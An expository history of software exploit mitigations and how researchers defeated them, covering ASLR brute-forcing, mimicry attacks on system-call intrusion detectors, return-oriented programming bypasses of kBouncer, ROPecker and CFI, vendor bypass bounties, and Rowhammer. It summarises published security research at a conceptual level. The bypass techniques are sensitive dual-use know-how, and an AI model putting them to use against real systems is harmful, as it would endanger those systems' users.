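A return-into-libc attacker needs to know where the library is in memory, so an obvious defense is to load it somewhere different each time a program starts. The PaX project added this defense to Linux in 2001 under the name address space layout randomization (ASLR). The system picks a random offset for each of three areas of memory, one of which holds the libraries.

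Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, asked how many guesses an attacker would need. An address on these machines has 32 bits. The lowest 12 can't vary because they give the position within a page, the unit in which the system hands out memory. PaX also didn't randomize the top four, because changing them would break up the space that programs need for large blocks of data. That leaves 16 bits, or 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible layouts.

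The experimenters attacked the Apache web server, which hands each connection to a child process with the same memory layout as its parent. Each guess overwrites the return address with a possible location of usleep(), a library function that pauses the program. If the guess is wrong, the child crashes, the connection closes at once, and the parent starts another child. If it is right, the connection hangs for 16 seconds. The attacker then knows the offset, and with it the address of every function in the library, including system().

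Since the layout stays fixed, the attacker never has to repeat a wrong guess. The right one is equally likely to come at any point in the sequence, so the average number of guesses is (65,536 + 1)/2, or about 32,768. In ten trials the attack took between 29 and 810 seconds, with an average of 216, which is roughly 150 guesses a second.

The time the attack took depended on the set-up. Apache had no known overflow at the time, so the experimenters added one modelled on a real bug in an Oracle module. They left Apache at its default of 150 simultaneous child processes, and they say this number limited their speed. A server that handled one connection at a time would have taken longer to break into, but the attack would have needed the same number of guesses. PaX was supposed to make that number impractically large.

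Choosing a new layout after every crash only doubles the attacker's average work. The attacker can no longer rule out layouts that have already failed, so each guess succeeds with probability 1/65,536 and an attack takes 65,536 guesses on average. Shacham and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to adding one bit of randomness, however often the system reshuffles.

The PaX developers also suggested a monitor that reacts to repeated crashes. If the monitor shuts the server down, anyone who can crash the server can take the site offline. If it acts only on the tenth crash in a minute, an attacker can make nine guesses a minute and succeed in about two and a half days on average. Randomizing more address bits helps far more. Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit machines to have at least 40 bits available for this, and at 150 guesses a second an average search would then take over a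 century.

That figure of a century applies only to an attacker who guesses, just as the 13 billion years for simple substitution applied only to someone trying keys one by one. PaX moves the whole library as a block, so a second bug that reveals one address inside it reveals all the others. Szekeres and colleagues write that such leaks can completely undermine randomisation, and that scripts running inside a browser make them easier to exploit.

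### Attack suites

By then designers had a choice of protections and no common way to compare them. In *A Comparison of Publicly Available Tools for Dynamic Buffer Overflow Prevention* (2003), John Wilander and Mariam Kamkar built 20 attacks by combining three choices: where the buffer is, what the attacker wants to overwrite, and whether the overflow reaches it directly or through a corrupted pointer. The best tool, ProPolice, stopped half of them. StackGuard stopped three, and six of the attacks got past every tool. In 2011 Wilander, Kamkar and three other researchers released RIPE, a successor with 850 attack forms, including return-into-libc and return-oriented programming. None of the widely used protections they tried stopped all of them.

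These suites improve on collecting exploits from Bugtraq because a grid of combinations includes attacks that nobody had bothered to write, while published exploits cluster around whatever was easiest at the time. That is why a protection that had stopped six of eight published exploits stopped only three of 20 attacks in a suite.

A suite is still a static test, however many attacks it contains. Its builders chose the attacks before they saw the next protection, and they could only combine known techniques. The suite includes corrupting a pointer to get around the canary because attackers had already published that technique. Designers can also read the list and design protections to stop the attacks on it. A protection that stops 840 of the 850 forms scores nearly 99 percent, but an attacker who knows the protection will start with one of the other ten.

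### Learning what is normal

Other researchers accepted that some attacks would succeed and tried to detect their effects. A program opens files, uses the network and starts other programs through requests to the operating system, known as system calls. In 1996 Stephanie Forrest and colleagues proposed recording the system calls a program makes in normal use and raising an alarm when the pattern changes. They took the idea from the immune system, which distinguishes the body's own cells from foreign ones.

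The usual version slides a window along the record and stores every run of six consecutive calls. Linux at the time had about 190 system calls, so about 47 trillion different runs of six were possible, and any one program produces only a tiny fraction of them. If a mail program suddenly opens a file, writes to it, listens for network connections and starts a second process, several of the runs in that sequence will almost certainly be new. The detector needs no description of the attack, so it seemed able to catch attacks nobody had seen before.

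Testing such detectors required both normal activity and attacks. In 1998 and 1999 the Lincoln Laboratory at MIT produced large sets of both for DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The normal traffic was artificial and was supposed to resemble traffic at an Air Force base. In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), John McHugh objected that the laboratory had published no evidence that it did so in the ways that cause false alarms. Real networks, for example, carry a lot of malformed but harmless traffic, which can set off false alarms. McHugh also saw no connection between the mix of attacks in the data and the mix a real site would face.

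A fixed sample can give a good estimate of false alarms only if it comes from real use, and the 1999 data came from a laboratory simulation. Every internet packet carries a counter that limits how many machines may pass it on. In 2003 Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan found that the values 126 and 253 appeared only in the hostile packets, apparently because of how the laboratory had set up its simulation. A detector could therefore have scored well by learning a quirk of the test network. Researchers kept using the data for years because there was little other public data of that size.

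### Mimicry attacks

Better data would have fixed the false alarm rates but would not have helped against attackers who know how the detector works. In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) note that designers usually measured detection on attacks that were popular at the time. They asked instead what an attacker could do with the detector's source code and a rough copy of its record of normal behaviour. They thought it fair to assume the attacker had both. The first assumption is Kerckhoffs's principle, and the second holds because the same program in the same configuration behaves much the same everywhere, so attackers can build the record on their own machines.

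Most detectors ignored the arguments of system calls, so some evasions were almost trivial. Opening the password file, for example, looked the same as opening a harmless library file. A more general method was to hide the harmful calls among normal ones. An attacker could give almost any system call an invalid argument, such as the name of a file that didn't exist, so that the call failed and had no effect. The detector still recorded the call, so the attacker could pad an attack with whatever calls would make the sequence look normal.

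Wagner and Soto turned this into a search problem. Let A be the set of all call sequences the detector accepts, and M the set of all sequences that achieve the attacker's goal. An undetected attack exists exactly when A and M share a sequence. If the detector stores runs of six calls, whether it accepts the next call depends only on the previous five, so A forms a network of a few thousand states linked by permitted calls. M is a short chain of the harmful calls in order, with any amount of padding between them. A standard algorithm combines the two and looks for a path through both, which took less than a second.

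Wagner and Soto tried it on pH, a detector by Anil Somayaji and Forrest, mainly because it was the only one whose source code they could get. pH counts the unfamiliar runs among a program's last 128 calls and delays each further call by 2ᵐ units of time, where m is that count. An attack that produces 20 unfamiliar runs therefore nearly stops. They trained pH on wu-ftpd for two days, with hundreds of file downloads, then picked an existing exploit more or less at random, which pH detected.

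Their first search found no way to disguise the exploit. Three of its calls, including the one that starts a shell, never occurred in the record of normal behaviour, so padding could not make them look familiar. The experimenters then revised the exploit to add a new root account to the password file, which removed the need for an interactive shell. The revised attack had eight harmful calls, and the search found a sequence of about 135 calls that contained all eight in order and had no unfamiliar runs. Finding it took a few hours once they had written the search program. A stricter alarm threshold would not have helped, because there was nothing unfamiliar to count.

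The researchers used a separate program to check the sequence against the record from training, and it found no mismatches. This shows that the sequence satisfied the detector's rule, but they did not build the finished exploit or demonstrate a complete break-in. To evade pH, the attacker also had to give up the shell and spend some hours of work. On the other hand, the training covered only file downloads. More varied use would have added sequences to the record and given the attacker more to choose from.

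Wagner and Soto were bothered that the original exploit included steps to escape from a chroot jail, a weak but common protection that confines a program to one directory. The same steps appeared in exploits for unrelated bugs. Attackers had made the bypass a standard component that they copied from one exploit to another. They could do the same with a bypass for any detector that became popular, so a detector's success against current attacks was a poor guide to how long it would remain effective.

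Wagner and Soto wanted intrusion detection researchers to follow the example of cryptographers, who expect cipher designers to be good at breaking ciphers and judge a new cipher by how well it withstands determined analysis. They wrote that researchers in their own field had no such practice, and called for work from the attacker's side as well as the defender's. Designers of machine-learning image classifiers faced much the same demand a decade later.

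Some later detectors were harder to fool because they also checked which part of the program had made each system call and which functions were active at the time. An attacker could no longer issue padding calls from injected code. *Automating Mimicry Attacks Using Static Binary Analysis* (2005) describes a way around these checks. The attacker alters pointers in memory so that control returns to the attack code after the program's own code makes each call. The calls then pass the extra checks, and the attacker only has to find a sequence of calls that the detector accepts, which Wagner and Soto had already shown how to do.

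## Defences against return-oriented programming, 2012 to 2015

By 2012 the main operating systems prevented programs from running instructions stored in writable memory. Attackers could still use return-into-libc, but only to call whole library functions. In 2007 Hovav Shacham had published a more flexible method called return-oriented programming (ROP), which builds an attack from short fragments of a program's own code. ROP became the usual way to exploit memory errors, and researchers began designing protections specifically against it. Two of the best known, kBouncer and ROPecker, stopped every exploit in their designers' tests, but other researchers bypassed both in 2014.

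### How gadgets make a program

The fragments, called gadgets, typically have a few instructions and end with a return. When the processor executes a return, it takes the next address off the stack and continues there, so an attacker who has overwritten the stack can decide where each return leads. For example, to add 14 and 36, the attacker writes five items onto the stack: the address of gadget 1, the number 14, the address of gadget 2, the number 36 and the address of gadget 3.

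1. The vulnerable function returns, and the processor goes to gadget 1. This gadget takes the next item off the stack, 14, and puts it in register A, a storage slot inside the processor. It then returns, which leads to gadget 2.
2. Gadget 2 puts 36 in register C and returns, which leads to gadget 3.
3. Gadget 3 adds C to A and returns to whatever address the attacker has put next.

An attacker with enough gadgets can perform any computation this way. Gadgets are plentiful partly because instructions on Intel processors vary in length. If the processor starts in the middle of a long instruction, it reads the remaining bytes as different instructions, so a program contains many unintended gadgets.

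Real attackers usually used ROP only to run a short chain that called a system function to make a region of memory executable. They then ran ordinary injected code from that region. The chain in one Adobe Flash exploit had 11 gadgets.

### kBouncer

In 2012 Vasilis Pappas of Columbia University won the $200,000 first prize in Microsoft's BlueHat contest for new protections against memory errors with his entry, kBouncer. According to Stephen McCamant's lecture slides on kBouncer, entrants had to supply a Windows prototype that slowed programs by no more than 5 percent and did not break existing programs. These rules favoured protections that check very little.

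*Transparent ROP Exploit Mitigation using Indirect Branch Tracing* (Pappas, Polychronakis and Keromytis, 2013) describes kBouncer, which uses a feature of Intel processors that records the 16 most recent indirect branches. An indirect branch is a jump, call or return whose destination the program looks up while running. Recording the branches doesn't slow the program, but reading the record takes time. kBouncer therefore reads it only when a program calls one of a list of sensitive Windows functions, since malicious code generally has to use the operating system to do damage. It then applies two tests.

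kBouncer's first test checks where each return in the record leads. In ordinary code, a function returns to the instruction just after the call that started it. Gadgets can begin anywhere, so a ROP chain usually contains returns to places that do not follow a call. If kBouncer finds one such return, it shuts the program down.

kBouncer's second test looks for chains of gadgets. Working backwards from the most recent branch, it counts how many stretches of code in a row look like gadgets, meaning that an indirect branch follows within 20 instructions. It treats eight in a row as an attack. The designers chose that number by using seven Windows applications for ordinary tasks, such as playing music and scrolling through documents. In 79,885 inspections, the longest run was five, and it occurred once.

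kBouncer stopped exploits for Internet Explorer, Flash and Adobe Reader, including one for a flaw in Reader that Adobe had not yet patched. The slowdown never exceeded 4 percent, even in programs written to trigger as many checks as possible.

Pappas and colleagues also considered attackers who adapt by using only call-preceded gadgets, which begin just after a call and so pass the first test. They found that at most 6.4 percent of the gadgets ending in a return were call-preceded, and that many of these were long and awkward to use. The exploits in their evaluation used 44 different gadgets, and only three were call-preceded. The designers concluded that an attacker would be left with "a severely limited set of gadgets", and they intended the second test to catch anyone who managed with those. But every public ROP exploit for Windows that they knew of failed the first test, so the exploits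 provided no evidence about how well the second test would work against an attacker who passed the first.

### ROPecker

kBouncer misses any ROP code that does its work without calling a function on the list. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2014), in *ROPecker*, tried to close this gap on Linux by checking more often. ROPecker allows the processor to run code from only two or four pages of memory at a time, or 8 to 16 kilobytes. When the program moves to another page, the processor raises an error, and ROPecker pauses the program to check for an attack before it makes the new page executable. Earlier research suggested that an attacker was unlikely to find enough gadgets in less than 20 kilobytes, so a ROP chain should have to leave the window and set off a check.

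At each check, ROPecker counts the gadgets in the processor's record of past branches. It also works out where the next few returns and jumps will lead, and adds any gadgets it finds there. It defines a gadget more narrowly than kBouncer does, as at most six instructions ending in an indirect branch, with no ordinary jumps before it.

In normal use of 32 Linux programs, the longest run of gadgets was ten. The shortest ROP chain that Cheng and colleagues measured had 17 gadgets. They recommended a threshold between 11 and 16, which would separate the normal runs from the measured ROP chains. ROPecker then detected an attack on a small demonstration program, a real exploit for the Linux file editor HT Editor, and simulated chains that a tool had generated for 253 programs.

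An attacker with a reason to break up a chain of 17 can do so, which makes the gap between ten and 17 less safe than it looks. In their threat model, Cheng and colleagues assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the target program, but they do not mention knowledge of ROPecker. They do discuss a "smarter adversary" who puts a long gadget after every ten short ones. In response, they propose adding up the counts from three successive checks, but acknowledge that this fails if the attacker inserts enough long gadgets.

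### Three ways to hide a chain

Carlini and Wagner assumed an attacker who knows the protection is there and how it works. They described three attack ideas, each aimed at a different assumption behind these designs.

One of Carlini and Wagner's methods was to build the whole attack from call-preceded gadgets. Few of these are neat sequences of two or three instructions, so they also accepted longer ones that contained jumps and had side effects, such as changing a register the attacker did not care about. This gave them far more gadgets to choose from.

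They also looked for gadgets long enough to pass as normal code. kBouncer does not count a stretch of more than 20 instructions as a gadget, so one such stretch in the right place ends a run of gadgets. The long stretch does not have to do anything useful, as long as it leaves the attacker in control and does not crash the program.

The third idea was to flush the processor's branch history, which holds only the last 16 branches. kBouncer checks this history only when the program calls a sensitive function, so an attacker can run any gadgets before then and make 16 harmless branches to push the evidence out. kBouncer's designers had already seen legitimate code do this by accident. Of the 52 sensitive Windows functions they measured, about two-thirds ran at least 16 indirect branches of their own before reaching the operating system, which would have erased the traces of an attack. They therefore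 made kBouncer read the history on entry to the function, before those branches run. An attacker could still flush the history deliberately just before the call.

Carlini and Wagner combined three techniques against kBouncer. They first prepared the attack with any gadgets they liked and stored the results in memory. They then flushed kBouncer's record of recent branches and ran one long gadget to end its count of consecutive short gadgets. Finally, they used fewer than eight call-preceded gadgets to load the stored values and make the system call.

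The researchers used this method to get the four exploits mentioned earlier past kBouncer, spending less than half a day on each. The exploits were for Internet Explorer 8, Adobe Reader, Adobe Flash and the media player MPlayer. Internet Explorer took the most effort. For MPlayer, one library contained 748 candidates for the long gadget, and the first one they tried worked.

To find out how much code an attacker needs, they also took the first ten programs on a Linux system that had at least 70 kilobytes of code and no address randomization. They found enough call-preceded gadgets in all ten, without using any shared libraries. This was a surprise even to them. An existing tool could build ordinary ROP chains for 80 percent of programs over 20 kilobytes. If only 6 percent of gadgets are usable, an attacker should need about 20/0.06, or 333 kilobytes, to do as well. Carlini and Wagner suspect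 that call-preceded gadgets are more varied than the rest, so a small number of them covers most of what an attacker needs. They also built the chains by hand, which may have helped. (The experiment did not show that the ten programs had vulnerabilities, only that they contained enough material for an attack if someone found one.)

An attacker could evade kBouncer even if it inspected the entire history. If the attacker uses call-preceded gadgets from the start and adds a long one before each run of short gadgets reaches eight, nothing in the history breaks kBouncer's rules.

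Similar methods defeated ROPecker. One attack put a long gadget after every ten useful ones. The attacker could also defeat the proposed count over several checks by running the long gadget several times in a row. A second attack loaded a few pages into the executable window, used only the gadgets on those pages, and flushed the record before moving on. Both attacks worked on the HT Editor exploit, the only real-world exploit in ROPecker's evaluation.

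Carlini and Wagner also found easier ways past ROPecker but deliberately left them out of these attacks. For example, a very common sequence on 64-bit machines loads six registers and returns. It has seven instructions, one more than ROPecker's limit for a gadget. The designers could have fixed this by raising the limit, so exploiting it would have shown little about the idea behind ROPecker. The attacks they used would still work after such fixes.

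### Moving the thresholds

Three other groups reached similar results in the same year. Davi, Lehmann and colleagues (2014), in *Stitching the Gadgets*, took five protections, including kBouncer, ROPecker and Microsoft's free hardening toolkit EMET, and combined the strictest version of each rule. The combined policy checked every indirect branch, so an attacker could not evade it by flushing the record. They still achieved arbitrary computation, using only gadgets from a single 848-kilobyte library that nearly every Windows program loads.

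Their hardest task was finding a long gadget that would not disturb the rest of the chain, which took "painstaking analyses and a stroke of luck". The one they chose writes to memory 13 times, and they directed all 13 writes to an unused 36-byte area. They used the gadget to rework exploits for Adobe Reader and MPlayer. The MPlayer chain, which originally ran 18 short sequences in a row, grew to 49 sequences and 380 instructions. The longer chain takes much more work to write but hardly any more processor time, and other attackers can reuse the long gadget.

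If kBouncer treated sequences of up to 40 instructions as gadgets, Davi's 23-instruction one would no longer end the count, but more ordinary code would count as gadgets too. When Davi and colleagues tried limits of 30 and 40 on three standard test programs, each produced about 20,000 function calls that came after more than ten "gadgets" in a row. kBouncer would raise fewer false alarms than this, because it checks only sensitive function calls and they counted at every call.

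Göktaş, Athanasopoulos and colleagues studied this trade-off in detail in *Size Does Matter* (2014). Their exploit for Internet Explorer used a 33-instruction gadget to break up the chain, and would have worked even if kBouncer had counted gadgets of up to 31 instructions and allowed runs of only five. They thought separate limits for each application might help, since some programs never produce long runs in normal use. But the same program might contain plenty of long gadgets, and no one could measure how much security a given pair of limits provided. Michalis Polychronakis, one of the co-authors, had helped design kBouncer, and a commercial security product was already using its technique by then.

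Felix Schuster and colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum concentrated on flushing the branch record. They found that an attacker needed no special gadgets, because calling an ordinary Windows text-comparison function made enough branches to fill the record.

### What an attack cannot do without

From these results, Carlini and Wagner concluded that anyone who blocks one feature of an attack should argue that the attack needs that feature. They added that if a protection records only part of what happened, its designers should also argue that an attacker cannot erase that record.

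kBouncer's designers had described chains of short gadgets as an "inherent" property of ROP. Chaining probably is, since a single gadget does very little. Shortness is not, and neither is returning to places that do not follow a call. Attackers had done both only for convenience, and Carlini and Wagner's chains of call-preceded gadgets, broken up by long ones, did without either.

The rule also suggests a better kind of protection. To hijack a program with ROP, an attacker has to send the processor somewhere the program would not normally go. A protection that prevented this would not depend on gadget length or the habits of exploit writers.

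### Control-flow integrity

Martín Abadi and three colleagues had proposed such a protection, called control-flow integrity (CFI), in 2005. Before the program runs, a tool lists the legitimate destinations of each indirect branch. These lists form the program's control-flow graph. The tool then adds a check before each branch that stops the program if the destination is not on the list.

Returns are difficult to handle with fixed lists. If a hundred places in a program call the same function, the list must allow the function to return to any of them, although only one is correct at any moment. The original design therefore added a shadow stack, a protected second copy of the return addresses like the one the PDF viewer's guard keeps.

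According to Davi and colleagues, the original scheme slowed programs by an average of 21 percent when it included a shadow stack. Accurate lists are also hard to work out without a program's source code. Later designers reduced the slowdown by dropping the shadow stack and merging lists. In these "coarse-grained" schemes, a return may typically go to any instruction that follows any call. kBouncer's first test uses the same rule, so chains of call-preceded gadgets bypass these schemes too. A second exploit by Göktaş and colleagues got past kBouncer and a coarse-grained CFI scheme together.

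### Why a 99 percent reduction was not enough

Designers of CFI schemes often measured their success by average indirect target reduction, or AIR. Suppose a program has n indirect branches and S places where a branch could land without protection. If the scheme allows branch number i to reach Tᵢ of them, then

AIR = 1 − (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) / (n × S).

A score of 99 percent means the average branch can reach only one-hundredth of the places it could before. In *Control-Flow Bending*, Carlini, Barresi and colleagues (2015) tested whether such a score is any indication of security. They wrote a C program of about 25 lines that reads up to 2,048 bytes into a 1,024-byte buffer. A second bug reveals part of the stack, so an attacker can get past canaries and address randomization. They then applied a coarse-grained policy stricter than several published ones.

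The policy scored 99.06 percent. It reduced the number of places a branch could land from 1,850,580 to 19,611. Nearly all of the original places were in the standard libraries that even this tiny program loads. The remaining places included 1,462 gadgets, of which the attacker needed five. Two loaded values into registers, one read from memory, one wrote to memory and one called a function of the attacker's choice. Together they let the attacker run any code with all of the program's permissions.

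AIR measures the average proportion of targets removed, but an attack depends on whether a few suitable gadgets are left. A program with 10 megabytes of code and a score of 99 percent still has about 100,000 permitted targets. Because AIR is an average, one branch with a very long list of permitted targets hardly affects the score if the other lists are short. AIR also weights all targets equally, so removing a thousand worthless ones improves the score more than removing the one that can call any function. kBouncer's designers had reasoned similarly when they found the 6.4 percent figure reassuring.

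Carlini, Barresi and colleagues proposed replacing the score with a Basic Exploitation Test. The tester writes a minimal program with a realistic vulnerability, protects it with the scheme being tested and chooses a goal, such as running arbitrary code. The tester then tries to reach that goal in any way the scheme allows. If the attack succeeds, the scheme will also fail on real applications, because larger programs give attackers more code to reuse.

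A scheme that protects 25 lines of code might still fail on a web browser, which contains millions. The test is useful because it takes few resources and rules out bad schemes early. But its result depends on someone seriously trying to defeat the particular scheme, whereas a computer can calculate AIR without anyone considering an attack.

### Attacking an ideal version of CFI

The designers of a scheme that failed could always reply that a more precise one would succeed. To avoid breaking one scheme after another, the same researchers defined the most precise fixed policy possible in principle. It allows a branch to go from one place to another only if the program makes that same move in some legitimate run, so any stricter fixed policy would block some legitimate runs. Nobody knows how to build the most precise policy, but an attack that obeys it would also get past every less precise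 version.

In a control-flow bending attack, the attacker changes the order of the program's steps or the data it uses. Unlike in a hijacking, every step is still one that the program could legitimately take.

Without a shadow stack, an attacker can fairly easily redirect a function's return to another permitted destination. For example, the library function memcpy copies blocks of memory. Programs call it from many places, so its return has a long list of permitted destinations. An attacker who controls what memcpy copies, and where to, can make it overwrite its own return address with any other address on the list. The program then continues after a different call to memcpy, perhaps in a part of the code that starts other programs.

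A shadow stack prevents this, but attackers can still misuse functions that the program calls legitimately. C's standard function for formatting text, printf, has an option that writes to memory the number of characters printed so far. The researchers proved that an attacker who controls the arguments can use a single call to printf to perform any computation. CFI does not detect this attack, because the program calls printf only from a place where it normally does.

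They then studied six real programs. They first asked whether a known vulnerability in each would let an attacker write freely to memory under the ideal policy. Separately, they assumed the attacker could write freely to memory once, and looked for a way the attacker could then do anything the program had permission to do.

| Program | Known bug gives free writing to memory under ideal CFI | Full control from free writing, no shadow stack | Full control from free writing, with shadow stack |
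|---|---|---|---|
| nginx (web server) | yes | yes | no |
| Apache (web server) | no | yes | yes |
| smbclient (file-sharing client) | yes | yes | yes |
| Wireshark (network analyser) | yes | yes | yes |
| Xpdf (PDF viewer) | could not reproduce the exploit | yes | no |
| MySQL (database client) | could not reproduce the exploit | yes | no |

Shadow stacks stopped attackers from gaining full control of three of the six programs, but attackers could still read those programs' memory. In Xpdf and MySQL, they could also run computations inside the program.

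CFI stopped the Apache exploit. The bug overwrites a single word of memory, which on some systems leads to a function pointer. Under CFI, an attacker cannot redirect that pointer anywhere useful, and so cannot go on to write freely to memory. nginx benefited from its design, in which one process starts other programs and separate worker processes handle requests from the internet. With a shadow stack in place, the researchers found no permitted route from the code a worker runs to the call that starts a program.

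smbclient was at the other extreme. Its purpose is to carry out commands on a file server, so an attacker can get it to do whatever the user could do there without leaving the permitted paths. Wireshark can save files, and an attacker who changes the file name can overwrite the list of keys that allow people to log in to the user's account. The researchers counted that as equivalent to running any code.

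Some entries in the table are more certain than others. A "yes" means the researchers found an attack and checked by hand that each of its indirect branches also occurs in normal use. A "no" means they did not find one. For nginx they could explain why an attack should be impossible, but for Xpdf and MySQL the evidence is mainly that capable people tried and failed.

CFI did not satisfy the necessary-feature rule, because an attacker can do a great deal of harm while keeping the program on permitted paths. But an attacker limited to those paths must study each program separately and cannot reuse the same five gadgets from a common library, so each exploit takes more work.

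### Shadow stacks and CFI in later systems

Processor makers have since removed most of the overhead of a shadow stack. Since 2020, Intel and AMD have sold processors with built-in shadow stacks, which keep the second copy of each return address in memory that ordinary instructions cannot change. Windows has supported this since 2020 and Linux since 2023, but only for programs built to allow it. Apple's phone processors instead began attaching a cryptographic signature to return addresses in 2018.

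Intel's hardware applies a coarse-grained policy, checking only that indirect jumps and calls land on an instruction marked as a permitted destination. Compilers can enforce a stricter policy for calls. LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, gives each function a signature based on the types of data it takes and returns, and allows a call to reach only functions whose signature matches the one the call expects. If many functions share a signature, an attacker can still choose among them.

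Houy, Kreyssig and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Guideline and Taxonomy to LLVM's Control Flow Integrity*, report that Android and Windows have integrated CFI successfully, while Linux has struggled to adopt it widely and the browsers Chromium and Firefox support it only to a limited extent. One reason adoption has been uneven is that older code sometimes calls a function through a pointer of the wrong type. This is technically an error, and although it is harmless without CFI, CFI shuts the program down for it.

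The same researchers took software containing four serious, recent vulnerabilities, compiled it with and without LLVM's CFI, and ran public exploits against both versions. CFI blocked two of the four. It cannot detect an exploit that corrupts only data unrelated to control flow, and LLVM's checks do not cover return addresses. This was a static test, and Houy and colleagues say that by "prevent" they mean stopping a specific exploit, and that CFI, like all mitigations, is "ultimately bypassable".

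## Vendors pay for attacks on their own protections, 2013 to 2025

Outside researchers bypassed kBouncer only after its designers had published it and a company had built its technique into a product. In 2013 Microsoft began paying people to attack the protections in Windows, and by 2016 its own red team was attacking a new protection before its general release.

### Paying for techniques

In June 2013, Microsoft announced the Mitigation Bypass Bounty, which offered up to $100,000 for a new way to exploit programs despite the protections in the latest version of Windows. Entrants could earn another $50,000 by also explaining how to stop the technique. The BlueHat Prize a year earlier had paid only for protections. Microsoft's stated aim in *Heart of Blue Gold* (2013) was to improve security "by leaps, instead of one vulnerability at a time".

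Most bug bounties pay for single vulnerabilities. Microsoft launched one of these at the same time for a test version of Internet Explorer 11, and *New Bounty Program Details* (2013) lists payments from $500 to $11,000, with more possible for the best reports. A report of that kind is worth little once the company has fixed the bug, whereas a technique for getting around a protection can work with hundreds of bugs, including ones that nobody has found yet. In Microsoft's *Bounty Evolution* (2013), Katie Moussouris compares mitigations to a shield and individual bugs to arrows, and argues that learning about a way around the shield is much more valuable than learning about a single arrow.

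Entrants had to supply a detailed paper and an exploit that worked against a real vulnerability with every current mitigation switched on. The technique had to be reliable and apply to a whole class of memory errors. Microsoft's *Mitigation Bypass and Bounty for Defense Terms* allow the exploit to use a vulnerability that Microsoft has already fixed, because the bounty tests what the mitigation adds.

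Microsoft gave JIT spraying, which Dionysus Blazakis published in 2010, as an example of a technique that would have qualified. Browsers translate the scripts in web pages into machine code as the scripts run. An attacker can write a script full of chosen numbers, which the browser copies into that machine code. If the processor starts in the middle of an instruction, it reads the numbers as instructions. Blocking execution of ordinary data doesn't help, because the browser has marked this code as executable. The attacker can also produce so much of this code that address randomization gives much less protection.

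James Forshaw, a researcher at Context Information Security, won Microsoft's first $100,000 bounty in October 2013. According to Microsoft's *Congratulations to James Forshaw Recipient of Our First $100,000 Bounty* (2013), a Microsoft engineer had also found a variant of the technique, but the company paid in full because Forshaw's submission was of such high quality and described other variants. If two people found related techniques at around the same time, attackers could plausibly have found them too.

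A month later Microsoft extended the offer to anyone who caught a new technique in a live attack, such as a firm investigating a break-in. Moussouris explained that black-market buyers pay more for an exploit that few others have and that will work for a long time. The exploit loses value if the vendor learns of the technique early.

By June 2018 the program had paid out more than $1 million, according to Microsoft (2018). Before it existed, the company had relied more on studying exploits from real attacks, so mitigations came some time after attackers first used a technique. The bounty sometimes kept a bypass unpublished until it was patched. In *Chakra JIT CFG Bypass* (2016), the security company Theori says it had planned to publish in July but submitted the bypass to Microsoft first. The article came out in December, after a patch.

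Under the later terms, a bypass that exploits a mitigation's design earns up to $45,000, and one that exploits a mistake in its implementation earns at most $15,000. Carlini and Wagner had made the same distinction when they ignored ROPecker's easily fixed loopholes.

The most popular target was Control Flow Guard (CFG), the CFI scheme in Windows. Between October 2017 and March 2018, Microsoft excluded several types of CFG bypass from the bounty, and in June 2018 it removed CFG from the bounty altogether. Microsoft said it now understood CFG's limitations and that further bypasses would not be valuable until it had improved the design. CFG stayed in Windows. So when a bounty excludes a protection, the vendor may already know how to bypass it.

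### Return Flow Guard

CFG checks where a program's indirect calls lead but doesn't check its returns. McGarr (2025) recounts in *Out Of Control* that attackers went back to corrupting return addresses in response. Microsoft tried to protect returns with Return Flow Guard, which appeared in a preview version of Windows 10 on 7 October 2016.

DannyWei, lywang and FlowerCode (2016), of Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, reverse-engineered the preview version. They found a software shadow stack, in which each function saved a second copy of its return address as it started, and wrote that this "effectively stops" attacks such as ROP.

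The design came from the Windows red team, which usually attacks test versions of Windows. Dave Weston of Microsoft described the work in TechRepublic's *Windows 10 security*. The second copies were in ordinary memory, so the team tried to hide them in the enormous 64-bit address space. It surrounded the copies with guard pages, which crash any program that touches them, so that an attacker searching memory would hit one before reaching the copies.

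The team then attacked its own design and found a race condition, a flaw that depends on which of two events happens first. Microsoft's *A quick introduction to return address protection technologies* (2024) describes the general problem with shadow stacks in software. An attack could go like this:

1. A call instruction writes the return address to the ordinary stack.
2. The attacker controls writes from another thread, a part of the same program that runs at the same time, and uses it to replace the address.
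3. The called function starts and saves the false address as its second copy.
4. The function ends, the two copies match, and the processor jumps to the attacker's chosen address.

The attacker's write is hard to time. The call overwrites a false address written too early, and the program crashes if the address is written too late, because the copies then differ. But programs with many threads make a huge number of calls, and Weston said that attackers could sometimes get past the check in them. *How to Survive the Hardware-assisted Control-flow Integrity Enforcement*, by Sun, Liu and Xu, lists a second defect: an attacker could reliably discover where the hidden copies were.

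Microsoft removed Return Flow Guard from the bounty on 31 January 2017, less than four months after the preview came out, and never included it in a finished version of Windows. It turned to the hardware shadow stacks it was designing with Intel, where the call instruction itself writes both copies of the return address, so there is no gap between the two writes.

Known ROP exploits would almost certainly not have revealed the race. They overwrite a return address after the function has saved its copy, which is exactly what Return Flow Guard detects. It took someone who knew when the program made the copy to see that an attacker could get in first. Designers who test their own work may overlook their own assumptions, but this team attacked software for a living, and the company was prepared to abandon the feature. (Apple later had its own attackers work on Memory Integrity Enforcement, a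 protection it released in 2025, while it was still in development.)

### A secret protection in memory chips

The makers of memory chips took the opposite approach with a protection against Rowhammer, a way of changing data in memory without writing to it. Frigo, Vannacci and colleagues (2020) explain in *TRRespass* how Rowhammer works. Each bit in a computer's main memory is stored as an electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks away, so the computer refreshes every cell about every 64 milliseconds. The cells are arranged in rows, and the computer has to activate a whole row to read anything in it. Each activation makes the neighbouring rows leak slightly faster. If a program activates the same rows often enough between two refreshes, some bits in the neighbouring rows flip.

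The rows that the program activates are called aggressors, and the ones that lose data are called victims. An attacker needs only to run a program that reads its own memory. If the victim row holds part of a page table, which determines what memory each program may use, one flipped bit can open up memory that belongs to the operating system. Researchers had used Rowhammer to take over Linux machines, phones and browsers, in some cases from a script in a web page. An earlier study had found about 85 percent of the DDR3 modules it tested vulnerable. (DDR3, DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory.)

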